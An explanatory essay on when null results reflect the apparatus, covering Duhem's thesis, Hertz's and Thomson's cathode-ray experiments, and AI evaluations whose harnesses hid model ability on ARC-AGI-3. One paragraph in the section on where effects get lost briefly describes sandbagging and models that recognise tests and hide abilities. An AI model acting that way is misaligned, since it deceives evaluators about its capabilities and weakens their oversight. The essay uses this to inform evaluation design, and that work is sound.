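# When a null result comes from the apparatus and not from nature

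## What a null result says and what it takes for granted

An experiment gives a null result when the effect it was designed to detect does not appear above the noise. Physicists have reported null results for the Earth's motion through space, magnetic monopoles and a heavy neutrino. People who test AI systems also report them, for example, when a model fails every attempt at a hard task or never shows an unwanted behaviour. The effect may be absent, or the result may be a false negative, meaning that the effect or ability exists but the test missed it.

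In *Doing Much About Nothing*, the physicist and historian Allan Franklin (2004) asks whether a null result means that the phenomenon is absent or that the apparatus and the analysis could not have detected it. The analysis matters because the corrections, selections and curve fits applied to raw readings can each erase a signal. Franklin's first case is the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887, which looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium of light waves, and found no sign of that motion.

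A null result is seldom a reading of exactly zero, because vibration, heat and other small disturbances nearly always leave some residue. Laymon and Franklin (2021), in *Replication Part II*, therefore describe it as zero within the experimental uncertainty. Somebody still has to judge that the residue is harmless. Galileo wrote that the larger of two falling bodies beat the smaller to the ground by two inches, and he took this to refute Aristotle's view that heavier things fall faster. The philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin (2020), in *Experimental expectations versus realities*, uses the case to illustrate one meaning of "null experiment", a comparison of two systems that turns up no difference. The term can also mean a search that finds no statistically significant departure from the null hypothesis, the assumption that a possible cause has no influence. A small, noisy study will often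 be null in this second sense without having measured anything close to zero.

### What the prediction depends on

A theory by itself rarely implies that a needle will move. The prediction comes from the theory together with a list of conditions. Write T for the theory, C1 to Cn for the conditions and E for the effect:

- If T and C1 and C2 and … and Cn, then E.
- E does not appear.
- Therefore at least one of T, C1, C2, …, Cn is false.

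The missing effect shows only that the conjunction is false, and T itself may still be true. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued this in the early 1900s, and Gillies, in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, calls it the Duhem thesis.

Duhem's example in *Physical Theory and Experiment* is a null result. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a ray of polarised light runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. O. Wiener deduced that, if so, a suitably polarised beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating light and dark bands. When he ran the experiment, no bands appeared, and he concluded that Neumann was wrong. But his deduction also assumed that the vibrations are perpendicular to the ray, that their mean kinetic energy measures the intensity of the light, and that the chemical attack on a photographic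 plate follows that intensity. Henri Poincaré later showed that Neumann's assumption is consistent with the experiment if one takes potential energy as the measure of intensity instead.

This does not justify always blaming the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, which counts beliefs about how instruments work among the things at risk in any test, describes two episodes with opposite outcomes. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the discrepancy. Duhem thought that the "good sense" of physicists would eventually settle such disputes. He was probably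 right historically, but that gives little help to someone who must decide now how to interpret a null result.

These conditions can be sorted into two kinds. A precondition must hold in the experiment before the theory predicts any visible effect, so if one fails, there is nothing to see even if the theory is right. A working condition must hold in the instrument for it to register the effect. If one fails, the instrument misses an effect that did occur.

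A precondition and a working condition can conflict, as they did in the long dispute over the ether. The precondition was that the ether flow through the apparatus, since otherwise the theory would not predict a shift in the light pattern. The working condition was that the apparatus's two arms stay at very nearly the same temperature, since a difference of 1/500 of a degree could produce a misleading reading. Several experimenters met the working condition with heavy insulation, and they found less and less of a shift as their instruments improved. Dayton Miller, who had used a less shielded instrument and kept finding a small effect, objected that the insulation might have shut out the ether along with the heat. As Laymon and Franklin tell it, the objection was reasonable enough to leave the matter at a stalemate on experimental grounds. A further consequence of Miller's own position ended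 the stalemate. If the small effect was real, readings from four periods in 1925 and 1926 should have agreed on one direction for the Earth's motion across the sky, and they did not.

### How much a null result should change one's mind

Logic treats the theory and the conditions alike: one of them is false, and that is all. Probability can do better, because some conditions are much more doubtful than others. The quantity that matters most is sensitivity, the probability that a test shows an effect of a stated size when the effect is present. Statisticians call it power. Let p be the probability one gave to the effect before the test (the prior), s the sensitivity, and a the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the test shows an effect when there is none. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the effect exists in spite of a null:

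P(effect | null) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

The numerator is the chance that the effect is real and the test missed it. The denominator adds to that the chance that there is no effect and the test showed none.

With a prior of 0.5, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 0.95, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and the other term is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, so a null result leaves a 5% chance that the effect exists. If the sensitivity is only 0.2, the numerator becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the other term stays at 0.475, so the chance is about 46%, close to the 50% the experimenter started with. If the sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, a null result carries no information, because it is equally likely with or without the effect.

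The prior matters too. Someone who began 90% sure of the effect should still give it a probability of about 32% after a null from the test with sensitivity 0.95. So two people with different priors can reasonably disagree after the same good null result, though both should now think the effect much less likely than they did before.

Many published studies aim for 80% power. *Replication of null results* points out that even then, a real effect of the assumed size produces a null 20% of the time, and more often if the power is lower. On the numbers above, the effect still has a 17% chance of being real after such a null. The usual significance test does not give this probability. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour. A researcher who wants to argue that an effect is absent needs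 another method, such as an equivalence test, which tests whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter, or a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect".

All of this assumes that the experimenter knows the sensitivity, which depends on whether Duhem's conditions hold. Suppose the test has a sensitivity of 0.95 when everything works, but there is a one in ten chance that an unnoticed fault makes it blind, so that it shows an effect only at its false-alarm rate of 0.05. The true sensitivity is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and at even prior odds a null leaves the effect with a 13% chance instead of 5%. If the same fault affects every run, repeating the test can never bring that chance below about 9%, because a blind instrument gives nulls equally often whether or not the effect exists. Near that limit, checking the instrument is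 more useful than running it again. Physicists often check it with a surrogate signal, a known stand-in for the effect that they pass through the apparatus.

### The parts of an AI evaluation

The same reasoning applies to tests of AI models. An AI evaluation gives a model a task and scores what it does. The model is a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. To open a file or run a command, it needs a harness, which is the software around the model in a test (prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits).

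*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of repairing a login system that has a security flaw involving an empty password. The harness sends the model a description of the problem and a list of the available tools. When the model requests a file, the harness reads it and returns the contents. When the model requests an edit, the harness makes it. This exchange continues until the model stops or reaches a limit. One common limit is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in an attempt. A grader, which can be a program, model or person, then decides whether the attempt counts as a success. Here the grader includes a program that checks whether the repaired system rejects an empty password. The log records the full attempt, including the inputs, reasoning, tool calls, outputs and grading.

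Anthropic's guide calls the software that lets a model act an "agent harness" or "scaffold", and the infrastructure that runs many attempts and adds up the scores an "evaluation harness". It also separates what a model wrote from what happened. A model may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the booking exists in the database. According to the guide, a test of an "agent" tests the model and the harness working together. Duhem's point applies here too, since a failed attempt shows that something in the combination of model, harness, task and grader went wrong.

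Duhem also remarked that a physicist always has two instruments in mind, the real one of glass and metal and an idealised one used in the calculations. An evaluation likewise involves both the test its designers describe, in which a model with working tools attempts a clear problem, and the test that ran on a particular server on a particular day. The log is the best evidence of what actually ran, which is why Anthropic advises against taking scores at face value until someone has read some of the logs.

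### Three different claims about a model

"The test found nothing" can support quite different conclusions about a model, and each has its own preconditions.

The boldest claim is that the model *cannot* do something. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful manifestation. A failed attempt is a fact about performance. To infer a lack of competence from it, an evaluator has to assume that the model had suitable instructions, tools and time, and that a model with the ability would have shown it under those conditions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that a benchmark score looks like a direct measurement but is an inference that presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task. The claim therefore depends heavily on elicitation, the effort made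 to draw out a model's best performance or a particular behaviour. It is also easier to refute than its opposite, because one genuine success with any harness is enough.

A weaker claim is that the model *does not* do something, such as deceive its users, though it may be able to. This claim is about how the model tends to act, so the test must include enough occasions on which the behaviour would be likely if the tendency existed. Suppose a model behaves badly in one conversation out of a thousand. A test of 100 independent conversations will miss the behaviour about 90% of the time, since 0.999 to the power of 100 is about 0.905. The evaluator would need roughly 3,000 conversations to reach a sensitivity of 0.95. These figures hold only if the test conversations resemble the ones in which the behaviour occurs.

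Another claim is that access to the model does not *help people* do something, such as carry out laboratory work that could lead to a weapon. Researchers call this help "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the term's usual meaning as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access, but avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not show. The experiment resembles a medical trial. A random half of the participants might get the model while the others work without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the methodological problems of such studies. The participants are part of the apparatus, so if they rarely open the model or do not know what to ask it, the trial can return a null result however useful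 the model could have been.

None of these claims follows from another. A model that cannot finish a protocol alone may still save a beginner weeks of reading, and one that can finish it may not help participants who distrust its answers. Showing that a model does not give dangerous instructions unasked does not show whether it could give them to someone who kept asking.

### Where an effect can get lost

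A real effect can disappear at several points between the cause an experimenter applies and the result the experimenter reports. The cause may never reach the thing under test, which was Miller's complaint about the insulated interferometers. Much the same happens when a harness fails to pass a model a file that the task requires. Or the cause may arrive but produce a response too small to detect, such as a shift in the light pattern smaller than the instrument's jitter, or a gain of a few percentage points in a trial with thirty people.

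Even a large response can be lost in the task or the analysis. Franklin recounts that physicists searching for a proposed neutrino with a mass of 17 keV asked whether the corrections they applied to their energy spectra, or fitting too wide a range of energies, could hide the small kink the particle would cause. AI graders can hide a result more crudely. Anthropic describes one that penalised the answer 96.12 because the expected value was 96.124991…

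These losses compound, so a test can often miss a real effect even when no single step looks especially weak. If an effect must get through four steps, with an independent 90% chance at each, it survives all four only 66% of the time. With even prior odds and the same false-alarm rate as before, a null from that test leaves about a one in four chance that the effect is real.

Lastly, an effect may be missed because the subject holds back, which has no counterpart in an interferometer. A model that deliberately underperforms in a test is sandbagging. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this could lead it to hide an ability or to behave better than it does in ordinary use. Better tools and a more careful grader do not remove either problem, and more attempts under the same conditions may only reproduce it.

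## When the cause never reaches the object tested

In 1883 the German physicist Heinrich Hertz tried to bend a beam of cathode rays with an electric field and saw no bending. He had connected a battery to two metal strips, one on each side of the beam, and assumed that this put a field between them, but the rays themselves had almost certainly removed it. The British physicist J. J. Thomson demonstrated the fault in 1897.

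Cathode rays appear in a glass tube that holds very little air. A high voltage between two pieces of metal in the tube makes something stream away from the negative one, the cathode, and the glass glows where the stream lands. A magnet bends the stream. According to the American Institute of Physics, the two main possibilities were that the rays were waves in the ether, perhaps similar to light, or some kind of material particle. Most physicists on the Continent preferred an ether process, while most in Britain preferred charged particles.

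An electric field looked like a good way to decide, because a negatively charged particle passing between two plates should swerve towards the positive one, while a beam of light should go straight. In the previous section's notation, T is "the rays are charged particles", E is the swerve, and one precondition is that an electric field exists where the rays pass.

### Hertz's experiment

Hertz (1883), in *Experiments on the Cathode Discharge*, describes a tube 26 cm long with a small aluminium cathode. The anode, the positive electrode, almost surrounded the cathode, so the main current stayed at that end and only the rays travelled on through a wire gauze. Beyond the gauze, a fine wire cast a sharp shadow on the glowing patch 12 cm further along. If the rays bent, the shadow would move. Hertz tested this with a magnet, and a field half as strong as the horizontal part of the Earth's was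 enough to shift the shadow noticeably.

He first put the tube between two strongly charged plates, and the glowing patch did not change. He did not trust this result because the plates were outside the glass, and he suspected that charges might rearrange themselves inside the tube and cancel the force. So he mounted two metal strips inside, 2 cm apart, and connected them to 20 Daniell cells, a standard battery of the time that gave about 1.1 volts per cell. Switching the battery on and off had no effect on the patch.

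Hertz then tried 240 cells of a more powerful kind. Without the cathode rays, they could not drive a current across the gap between the strips. Once the rays filled the gap, the battery discharged through it and the discharge turned into an arc. Even 20 or 30 cells could do this. Hertz recognised the behaviour because the physicist Wilhelm Hittorf had already found that a very small voltage can break through a space full of cathode rays. Hertz added a large resistance to the circuit to limit the current. The patch was then somewhat distorted near the negative strip, but the shadow midway between the strips had not visibly moved.

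Hertz then calculated how fast charged particles would have to move for the magnet to have the larger effect on them. An electric field of strength E pushes a particle of charge e with a force eE, and a magnetic field of strength B pushes it with a force evB, where v is its speed. The magnetic force is therefore larger only if v is greater than E/B. Hertz used values of one Daniell cell per millimetre, about 1,100 volts per metre, for the electric field and about 10 microteslas, in modern units, for the magnetic field. The speed had to be more than eleven "earth-quadrants" a second, a quadrant being the 10,000 km from the pole to the equator. That is 1.1 × 10⁸ metres per second, over a third of the speed of light, and Hertz thought it improbable.

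Another experiment in the same paper seemed to support this result. Hertz surrounded part of a tube with a metal sleeve connected to an electrometer, an instrument that detects charge. The needle only wavered by ten or twenty divisions with the rays, but swung by an estimated two to three thousand when he replaced them with a metal rod connected to the cathode. He concluded that the electrical properties of the rays were "either nil or very feeble" and that they were most closely related to light.

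### How the rays removed the field

The tube still contained some gas, and the rays made it able to conduct. A thin gas is ordinarily an insulator because its molecules carry no net charge, so a field cannot make them drift. Cathode rays knock charges loose from the molecules and leave ions, which are atoms or molecules with a positive or negative charge.

With a battery connected, the positive ions drift to the negative strip and the negative ions to the positive strip. They gather there in thin layers, whose field opposes the field of the strips. Ions keep arriving until almost no field is left in the middle to move them. The rays keep making new ions, so the layers last as long as the beam does.

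The battery still holds the strips at different voltages, so a voltmeter across its terminals could give a normal reading. But nearly all of the voltage difference now lies across the thin layers beside the strips, mostly next to the negative one, so there is hardly any force on the beam in the middle, where the wire's shadow fell. This probably also explains the distortion Hertz saw near the negative strip, where some of the field remained.

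Hertz moved the strips inside the tube because he worried that charges there would cancel a field applied from outside. But the gas could cancel a field applied from inside just as well. Adding battery cells did not help much, since a stronger field only pulls more ions into the layers that cancel it. Charged and uncharged rays would both have gone straight through the middle of the tube, so the undisturbed shadow was not evidence for one theory over the other.

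### Thomson's repetition

Others besides Hertz failed to see a deflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Experiment in Physics* mentions several such experiments, most notably Hertz's, as a problem for the particle view. Thomson at first got the same null result. If these experiments shared a fault, their agreement added very little to the evidence against that view.

Thomson suspected the gas and measured how well it conducted. He connected the upper plate in the tube to a battery and the lower one to a condenser, which stores charge, and an electrometer. The electrometer's needle always moved when the rays were on, which showed that charge was crossing the gas between the plates. But the gas conducted much less as Thomson pumped more of it out. At the lowest pressure at which the tube still worked, raising the voltage on the upper plate to as much as 400 volts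 only slightly increased the leak to the lower one.

This suggested repeating Hertz's experiment in a much better vacuum. Smith (1997), in *J. J. Thomson and The Electron*, reports that Thomson was already blaming the conducting gas for Hertz's null in a lecture in April 1897. He gave this explanation before publishing the successful deflection in October that year, which counts in his favour. The work was slow because the rays drove gas out of the glass walls and spoiled the vacuum, so Thomson and his assistant had to run the tube and pump it out again several times. The lower pressure was also essential to showing a true effect of the field, free of conduction, according to Europhysics News (2011).

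Thomson's plates were aluminium, 5 cm long and 1.5 cm apart, and he read the position of the glowing spot on a scale at the end of the tube. In the good vacuum, the spot moved down when the upper plate was negative and up when the lower plate was negative, as a negatively charged beam should. The deflection was proportional to the voltage, and Thomson could detect it with only 2 volts on the plates.

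The expected size of the deflection follows from ordinary mechanics. Let V be the voltage between the plates, d their separation and L their length. The field is V/d, so a particle of charge e and mass m accelerates sideways at (e/m)(V/d). It spends a time L/v between the plates and leaves with a sideways speed equal to the acceleration times that time. Dividing by its forward speed v gives the angle in radians, so long as the angle is small:

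θ = (e/m)(V/d)L / v²

In one of Thomson's runs with air in the tube the field was 15,000 volts per metre, which corresponds to 225 volts across the gap. He found a speed of 2.8 × 10⁷ metres per second and a mass-to-charge ratio that works out, in modern units, to e/m = 7.7 × 10¹⁰ coulombs per kilogram. Then

θ = (7.7 × 10¹⁰)(15,000)(0.05) / (2.8 × 10⁷)² ≈ 0.074

or about 4.2 degrees. The angle he measured was 8/110, or 0.073. The match is not an independent test of the theory, because Thomson obtained both e/m and v from this deflection and from the magnetic field that produced an equal one. He did have another method, which used the heat and charge that the rays delivered to a target. By Smith's account its values of m/e ran from 0.31 to 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ in Thomson's units, against 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the run above. At the same speed, those values predict an angle between about 1.3 and 4 times the one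 observed. That is poor agreement for a precise measurement, but it is good enough to show that a charged beam should have swerved by several degrees.

Given this formula, the 2-volt observation also looks rather impressive. At the speed just given, 2 volts would turn the beam by only 0.00065 radians and move the spot by less than a tenth of a millimetre for every 10 cm it travelled beyond the plates. Thomson's rays were presumably slower when he made that observation. The angle is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so halving the speed makes the angle four times as large.

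The same numbers suggest that Hertz's shadow would have moved by about 0.8 mm if his rays had Thomson's speed and the field from his 20 Daniell cells had really been there. The weak magnetic field that he found sufficient, acting over the same 12 cm, would have moved it by only about 0.2 mm. This comparison is rough, since the magnet probably acted on more of the beam's path than the strips did, but it suggests that Hertz's indicator was sensitive enough and that the missing field was the main problem.

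Hertz's speed argument was also weaker than it looked. Smith reports that Thomson measured speeds from roughly 7% to 43% of the speed of light, so the fastest rays exceeded the speed Hertz had thought improbable.

### The spot that crept back

A sceptic could still have argued that Thomson's change to the vacuum might have created the effect he found instead of uncovering it. Supporters of the ether theory already had an explanation of this kind. When the rays bent near electrodes at very high voltages, these physicists attributed the bending to the electric discharge between the electrodes and not to the field.

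The best evidence against this came from a vacuum that was barely good enough to show a deflection. When Thomson connected the plates to the battery, the spot jumped to one side, as it had in the better vacuum, but then crept back to where it had started while the battery was still connected.

Screening by ions predicts this. When the plates are first connected, the ions have not had time to move, so the field is present and deflects the beam. The gas is now so thin that it conducts very badly, and the layers beside the plates take a while to build up. As they do, the field fades and the beam straightens. In Hertz's tube the gas was presumably denser and the layers formed too fast for anyone to notice a movement. The spot would never have moved if electric fields did not affect the rays, and it would have moved and stayed there if the rays were charged and the gas played no part.

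The creeping spot also gives a better comparison than a good vacuum against a bad one. Changing the vacuum changes several other things, including the voltage the tube needs and the speed of the rays. With the creeping spot, Thomson had the same tube, gas, rays and battery throughout, and only the time since the plates were connected varied.

Thomson also put a large voltage, about 200 volts, on the plates. The deflection was large, but every now and then the gas broke down, and when a bright discharge passed between the plates, the spot jumped back to its undeflected position. If discharges caused the bending, as the ether theorists believed, the spot should have moved further from it.

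The conducting gas also explained an odd result in another of Thomson's experiments. The French physicist Jean Perrin had caught cathode rays in a metal cylinder and found that they brought negative charge with them. Thomson repeated this with the cylinder off to one side, so that the rays reached it only when he bent them with a magnet. The charge rose and then leveled off, although the rays kept arriving, because the gas was leaking charge away as fast as they delivered it. Thomson had measured the conduction separately, and it affected an experiment that did not test deflection, so he did not have to invent it to rescue the particle theory.

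The argument seems to have persuaded other physicists too. Smith writes that opposition to the particle view died out within months of the October paper, though Thomson's further claim, that the particles were smaller than atoms, began to win acceptance only after 1899. Hertz's null result had not persuaded everyone before then. Arthur Schuster, who had taught Thomson in Manchester, continued to treat the rays as charged particles and in 1890 estimated limits for their mass-to-charge ratio.

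### Whether Hertz should have known

In *Going Wrong*, the philosopher of science Giora Hon (1995) calls it ironic that Hertz's apparatus, which amounted to the prototype of the oscilloscope, helped to show that cathode rays had little to do with electricity. A classic oscilloscope steers cathode rays with electric fields. The essay's subtitle names both making a mistake and falling into an error, and either arguably describes what happened to Hertz.

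It seems plausible that Hertz could have avoided his mistake, since nearly all the clues are in his own paper. He suspected that charges inside the tube could cancel a field. He watched a battery discharge through a gap that had insulated until the rays entered it, and he cited Hittorf's discovery of the same effect. He also seems to have known that he could not take the battery's voltage at face value. According to the German original, *Versuche über die Glimmentladung*, a thousand of his large cells in good condition gave nearly the voltage of 1,800 Daniell cells. The 240 he used should therefore have given about 22 Daniells per millimetre, enough to drive the beam into one of the strips. Yet he claimed only that a force of one to two Daniells per millimetre had no effect, and he did not explain how he knew that even this much was present.

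The German wording is more careful than the English translation. In the translation, the rays are not deflected by any electromotive force "existing" in the space they crossed. Hertz's phrase was closer to "any that can come about at all" in that space, which leaves open the possibility that very little can. He also wrote that the main result may well count as established, which the translator turned into "may certainly be regarded as correct".

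But it is much harder to say that Hertz should have pumped more gas out of the tube. He proposed that a magnet bent the rays by altering the medium they travelled through, much as a magnetised material rotates the polarisation of light, and not by pulling on them directly. If an electric force bent the rays in a similar way, a thinner gas would presumably leave it less to act on, so pumping harder would seem likely to weaken the effect. Hertz did not spell out this consequence, so this is a reconstruction of how the choice would have looked to him. The expectation was not entirely foolish, because Thomson found that once the deflection had appeared, it became smaller as the pressure fell further. The tube then needed a higher voltage, which made the rays go faster. Only someone who already suspected that the conducting gas was hiding the deflection would have had a strong reason to look for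 the pressures in between.

It seems fairer to fault Hertz for his conclusion than for his vacuum. He had enough evidence to doubt that there was a field in the middle of the tube, even if he did not know how to restore it. Given that doubt, the experiment supported only the claim that no deflection was visible while the gas was conducting, and it left the nature of the rays open.

### Checking the cause where it is supposed to act

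The practical rule is to measure the precondition at the object being tested rather than rely on the control settings. Hertz knew from his cells and wiring what voltage he had applied to the strips, but the predicted deflection depended on the field at the beam. The same problem arises in an AI evaluation when the settings list a tool as available but the harness never passes it to the model.

The check also has to take place while the experiment is running. Hertz's gap insulated well with the rays off, so a check then would have found nothing wrong, but the beam he wanted to test destroyed the field. Thomson measured the gas with the rays on, though he was still measuring a leak of charge and inferring from it what had happened to the field. The creeping spot was valuable additional evidence because the beam's own movement showed the field fading.

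A test of the instrument can easily miss this kind of fault, because a surrogate signal tests only the parts of the apparatus that it passes through. Hertz's magnet was a sensible surrogate, and it proved that a small bending of the rays would show up in the shadow. But ions beside the strips do not block a magnetic field, so the magnet tested the apparatus from the beam to the shadow and not from the battery to the beam, where the failure was.

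It helps to record whatever the precondition depends on, even if it seems unimportant at the time. Hertz's description of the deflection test gives the length of the tube, the size of the cathode, the spacing of the strips and the number of cells, but not the gas pressure, so nobody can now calculate how much of the field was left.

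## When the harness stops a model from using its abilities

A language model keeps no memory from one request to the next, so anything it needs to know about a task, including what it did a moment ago, has to be in the text the harness sends it. A harness can therefore make a capable model fail by leaving something out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a clear case. OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at a set of puzzle games, and found that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

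### One turn of an agent's work

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. At each turn the harness sends the model its standing instructions, a record of earlier turns and the current screen as text. The model writes private reasoning and then a visible reply that names a move. The harness finds the move in the reply, plays it and selects what to keep for the next turn.

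In a long task, the record of earlier turns can outgrow the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once, and the harness then has to shorten the record. Rolling truncation deletes the oldest messages, so the beginning of the task is lost whether or not it matters. Compaction replaces them with a summary, which can also omit an important fact. A harness may also drop the model's private reasoning and keep only its moves and visible replies. The model can then see that it pressed a certain key eleven turns ago, but not what it was trying to find out.

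A harness can also lack tools that the model could use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an extra test in which GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs, using tools that ARC Prize's ordinary tests don't provide. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. A harness can also misread the model's reply. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the harness accepts a move in plain text or a structured format, and it retries if a structured reply is invalid. Without the retry, a misplaced bracket could count as a failure to play the game.

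These faults can lower a model's score without producing an error message, even when the run finishes and the grader works. An incomplete log can make the cause harder to find. For example, ARC Prize's harness shortens very long reasoning before sending it to the foundation's server, so only the recordings on the tester's computer contain the full replies.

### The games and how ARC Prize scores them

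Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and that the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 games called "semi-private" because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers, which carries a small risk of a leak.

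The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If h is roughly the median number of moves among people who finished a level, and the model took a moves, its score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An unfinished level scores zero. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, at which point the harness ends the attempt. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth is worth 5/15.

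At launch, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 scored 0.10%. These scores are very low, but the models may still have made some progress. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, in three times as many moves as a human, would score 1/15 × 1/9, or about 0.7%.

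ARC Prize contrasted these results with humans' ability to solve 100% of the games, but the two figures are on different scales, because the 100% means only that some people finished each game. The online commenter momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that the metric guarantees high human scores and penalizes anything below them. The objection has some force, since OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. That is still far more than any model scored in March.

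### What the low scores seemed to show

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a May 2026 study of 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attributes the failures to the models' reasoning. Their official scores were 0.43% and 0.18%. The models noticed that a key rotated an object but did not work out what the rotation was for. They finished a level and then failed to apply what they should have learned from it. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect but then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of committing to the rule.

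A model that lost its reasoning after every move would probably behave similarly. The standard tests did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning either, so ARC Prize had to study it in a separate mode that prompted the model to describe its thinking more explicitly. The diagnosis may still be right. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory and keep acting on it, which is harder to explain by a missing record.

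### Retained reasoning and compaction

When OpenAI's researchers looked at attempts by the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, they too thought at first that the model was not very bright. It spent a long time on each move and made little progress. Then they noticed that the harness discarded all private reasoning after each move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh from past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

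A 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes at least one character, the record can hold no more than 42 screens under that limit. ARC Prize mentions a level in one public game that takes about 50 moves. Even a model that played it as well as a person would lose the record of the first screens before finishing the level.

OpenAI reran the public games through its newer developer interface, using two settings it already used in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. One setting kept the model's reasoning in the conversation, and the other replaced truncation with compaction. The size of the context window hardly changed, but the score nearly tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. In one of the games, no leading model on the official leaderboard had finished any level beyond the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol now finished all six.

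The model wrote less and spent less time on each move, as one would expect if it no longer had to work out the game again every turn. If the higher score had come from longer thinking, the model would have written more. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it reported the gain for both settings together, so it is unclear how much of the 25 points came from each. But the model, the games and the scoring were the same in both runs, and the settings contained no information about the games.

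The result did not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than its competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5's official score came from the semi-private games, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the official harness, compared with 13.3% on the public ones. It is unclear which set is harder in general, because the launch paper calls the public games easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder.

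A model can still play well after truncation if the information is kept somewhere else. In mid-2026 ARC Prize gave its top interim prize for open-source entries to The Duck, a harness by the company Tufa Labs that also deletes the oldest messages. But The Duck stores the game state as variables in a running Python session, which a small open model can examine by writing code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that saves confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. However, adding software does not always help, and Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made its model play worse.

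### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI that general-purpose settings were acceptable if every customer could use them, but harnesses built for the benchmark were not. The Decoder reports that he acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought it tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

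In September 2026 ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does. These are the scores on the semi-private games, with the adapter's lead in percentage points:

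| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Adapter's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The model scored 34 points higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than on the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 a run, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the standard harness.

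In the standard column, the score falls as effort is reduced, down to 17.5%, but then doubles when effort is set to none. This odd result fits OpenAI's account of the problem. With no private reasoning, the model may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness can carry forward. At low effort, it may think in private, where the next turn cannot use it. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each result, so chance may also have played a part.

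The harness explains only part of the improvement over earlier models. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so the newer model was much better at playing under the same restrictions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% and so credited the model with a gain that came partly from the adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* table makes this mistake easy because it lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column.

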